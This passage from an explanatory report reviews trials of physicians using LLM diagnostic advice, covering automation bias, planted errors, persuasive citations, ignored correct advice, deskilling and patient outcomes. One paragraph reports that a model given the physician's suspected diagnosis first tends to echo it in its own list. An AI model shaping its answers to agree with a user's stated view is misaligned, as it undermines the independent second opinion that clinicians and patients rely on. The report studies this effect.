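Most studies contain too few wrong suggestions to measure automation bias well, so some researchers plant errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six general clinical cases, not selected for rare diseases, and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six suggestions.

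Physicians' diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% when all the advice was sound and 73.3% when the advice on three of the six cases was flawed, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If both groups scored the same on the three cases where both received sound advice, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The effect may be larger among physicians who relied on the advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

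Part of this loss comes from missing the benefit of correct advice, which the comparison group received, rather than from automation bias. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

The result still shows that training only partly protects physicians against bad AI advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) reports that AI-literacy training raised accuracy by 27.5 points in an earlier trial, so such training may help physicians use good advice without reliably helping them detect bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of 72 physicians, in which reliability warnings raised scores by 7.6 points when half of the suggestions contained planted errors.

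Experience also protects physicians only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
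| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. The experiment concerned breast imaging, not LLMs or rare diseases, so the percentages don't transfer directly. But even very experienced radiologists lost more than a third of their accuracy on material they knew well. A rare disease specialist may be more easily misled by a suggestion about a disease they have never seen.

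#### Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied CORA, a system that, like DeepRare, shows sources for its answers. CORA used Llama-4 Scout, an open model from 2025. Forty-six physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin diseases, most of which were not rare. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

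Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians' judgement of the citations was closely linked to what they did when they and CORA disagreed.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician wrong: physician accepted the correction | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong and the physician right: physician gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

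Physicians were good at rejecting wrong answers when the cited sources looked irrelevant, but bad at it when the sources looked relevant. The second row contains only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomise citation quality. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others, which could have made both the answers and their sources look better.

The pattern is still a concern for DeepRare, because citations like the OMIM one it gave for the kidney patient could persuade a physician to give up the right answer.

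#### When the losses exceed the gains

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice caused more errors than it corrected. Pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, the pathologists switched sides to agree with the AI. These switches corrected 29 errors and introduced 38 new ones. Under time pressure, the pathologists did not follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates were further from the truth.

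| Experiment | Cases | Corrected | Spoiled | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Rare orthopaedic diseases | 435 of 1,680 | 0 | +26 points |
| Chanda and colleagues | Skin diseases, mostly not rare | 110 of 736 | 23 | +12 points |
| Chen and colleagues, screening | Rare and other diseases | about 150 of 1,287 | about 70 | about +6 points |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Tumour samples | 29 of 560 | 38 | −2 points |

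These experiments differ too much to rank the systems fairly, but they show how much the number of wrong suggestions matters. In a randomised trial of lung pathology reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in only 2.3% of assisted readings, and more readings improved than worsened. DeepRare's first suggestion is wrong in about four out of ten cases, so its users would have to reject bad advice far more often than the pathologists in that trial.

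### Correct advice that physicians do not take

A physician and a model together could do better than either alone, because each can be right where the other is wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians would have reached 94% accuracy if they had accepted every correct answer from CORA and rejected every wrong one. Instead they reached 82.6%, below CORA's accuracy of about 87%. They rejected 61 correct suggestions that would have fixed an error, a larger problem than the 17 correct answers they gave up after wrong advice.

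A trial of 50 physicians in general specialties found even less benefit. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises it, physicians with access to an LLM scored 76% and those with ordinary resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM, GPT-4, scored 16 points higher on its own than the physicians with ordinary resources.

The way physicians used GPT-4 could partly explain this. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same general cases to test a customised version that compared its own analysis with the physician's and commented on the differences. Among the 70 physicians, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who worked on the case first scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw the analysis. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians came much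 closer to it than in the earlier trial.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to patients, physicians who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher than those who saw it second. In the second group, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Showing the AI the physician's opinion first also changed its answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them first, and 3% when it was not. If a clinician tells an LLM which disease they suspect, it may therefore agree partly because they named it. To get an independent second opinion, the clinician can enter the findings without the suspected diagnosis.

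Neglect of correct AI advice seems common in rare diseases too. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that individual physicians corrected 35% to 47% of their initial errors with AI help. Some of the remaining errors probably followed wrong advice, so these figures don't measure neglect directly.

Chen and colleagues suggest two causes for the gap between RareLens and the physicians it assisted. People may distrust an algorithm that contradicts them and may stick to a diagnosis they have already given. Chen and colleagues also cite a review of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI were on average less accurate than the better of the two alone.

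These results don't mean that physicians should defer to the model. Physicians cannot know in advance which suggestions are correct, and rejecting an unfamiliar diagnosis may be reasonable if they have no time to check it. In practice, they can also question the patient or order a test, which these experiments did not allow.

### Whether physicians lose skill

Regular use of AI could make physicians worse at diagnosis when the software is unavailable or wrong. The experiments above can't show whether this happens, because they tested immediate performance rather than ability months or years later.

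*Large language models in emergency medicine education* notes that much of the concern about medical trainees rests on opinion and survey papers. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a study that tracked AI use and critical thinking over time, but the study relied on participants' own reports, and doctors' impressions of their critical thinking may not match how well they diagnose.

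Doctors have little specific skill to lose in diagnosing a disease they see once in a career. The greater risk is to general skills, such as taking a good history, noticing which finding doesn't fit and deciding when to keep looking. Clinicians need these skills to catch an invented finding in DeepRare's list, so losing them would also weaken oversight.

AI help could instead teach physicians about diseases they had never encountered. The orthopaedic physicians rated Claude's educational value highly, but Li and colleagues did not later test the physicians without Claude. A direct test would be to have some physicians use an AI system for several months while others work without it, then give both groups new cases to diagnose without AI.

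### Effects on patients

The evidence on time to diagnosis is mostly hypothetical. The RaDaR researchers gave the model the records of 113 patients with confirmed rare diseases, one visit at a time. In 61% of cases, its list of up to ten diseases included the correct one before doctors had recorded any suspicion of it. For one patient with a 16-year history of overgrown fatty tissue, RaDaR suggested the correct genetic condition from the record of the first visit. Doctors considered it at the fourth visit, and a tissue test later supported it.

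The average potential saving was 1.9 months, with a plausible range of about half a month to three months. These patients had waited 46 months on average from first symptom to suspicion of the correct disease, including 40 months before they reached the participating hospitals. A tool used only at a specialist hospital would therefore leave most of the delay unchanged. Using it earlier might save more time, but patients' records would probably contain less information at that point.

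Even the 1.9-month figure assumes that doctors would have picked the correct disease from the list and acted on it at once. The physician experiments suggest that they often would not have.

The same analysis could not measure the consequences of false leads, because every patient had a rare disease and the researchers did not count tests that wrong suggestions might have prompted. The physician experiments didn't measure them either, since participants diagnosed written cases and no patient underwent a test or treatment as a result. The Boston Children's study produced confirmed diagnoses, but it also didn't measure the consequences of false leads.

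Researchers therefore still don't know whether giving physicians an LLM-based diagnostic agent shortens the wait for patients with rare diseases, how many needless tests it causes, or how often its errors harm someone. A trial could answer these questions by assigning some clinics to use the agent and following all their patients, including those who turn out not to have a rare disease. The RaDaR researchers warn that a randomised trial in routine care could take years, because eligible patients are scarce and diagnosing them takes a long time.
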